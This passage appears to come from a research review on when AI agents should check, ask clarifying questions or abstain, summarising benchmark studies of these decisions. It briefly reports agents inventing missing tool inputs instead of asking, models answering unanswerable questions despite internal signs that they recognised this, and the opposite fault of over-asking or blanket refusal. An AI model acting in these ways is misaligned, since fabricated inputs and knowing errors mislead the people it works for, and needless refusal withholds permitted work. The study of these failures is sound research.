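In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, but the models still made mistakes. Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. The models therefore had trouble both forming credences and turning them into decisions, though each model went through each scenario only once. Outside the benchmark, agents rarely know the costs and error rates, so these results don't show how well the models would judge whether a check is worthwhile if they had to estimate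 those numbers.

Studies of unclear instructions have found the opposite fault, that agents ask too little. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information and could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. These rates don't show how many of the missing details were worth asking about. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks, provides a way to find out, which is to measure how much performance improves per question.

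*AgentAbstain* cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing inputs for a tool when they could have asked for them. Its own tests pair each case where the agent should hold back with one where it should act, so an agent can't do well by always refusing.

Telling models to ask clarifying questions doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model by rewarding it according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, and for asking only when the request was ambiguous. This resembles deciding how much effort to spend on a check by its value, although a more probable answer is useful only if it improves what the agent does. *CLEAT* (2026) also trained an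 agent to ask. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases across vague and clear instructions. Other methods asked at similar rates but were much less accurate, so the rate of asking alone is a poor measure.

An agent that can neither check nor ask may have to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even the leading models of the time often answered questions that had no answer or rested on a false assumption. Larger models were no better overall. Extra reasoning training improved models' answers to ordinary questions but made them worse at abstaining, while a carefully written system prompt helped somewhat. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, even when the models went on to answer. Both studies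 predate the models that Chu and Huang tested. Declining to answer a question may do little harm, but in the cold store, an agent that declines to decide leaves the stock where it is, at an expected cost of 1,538.
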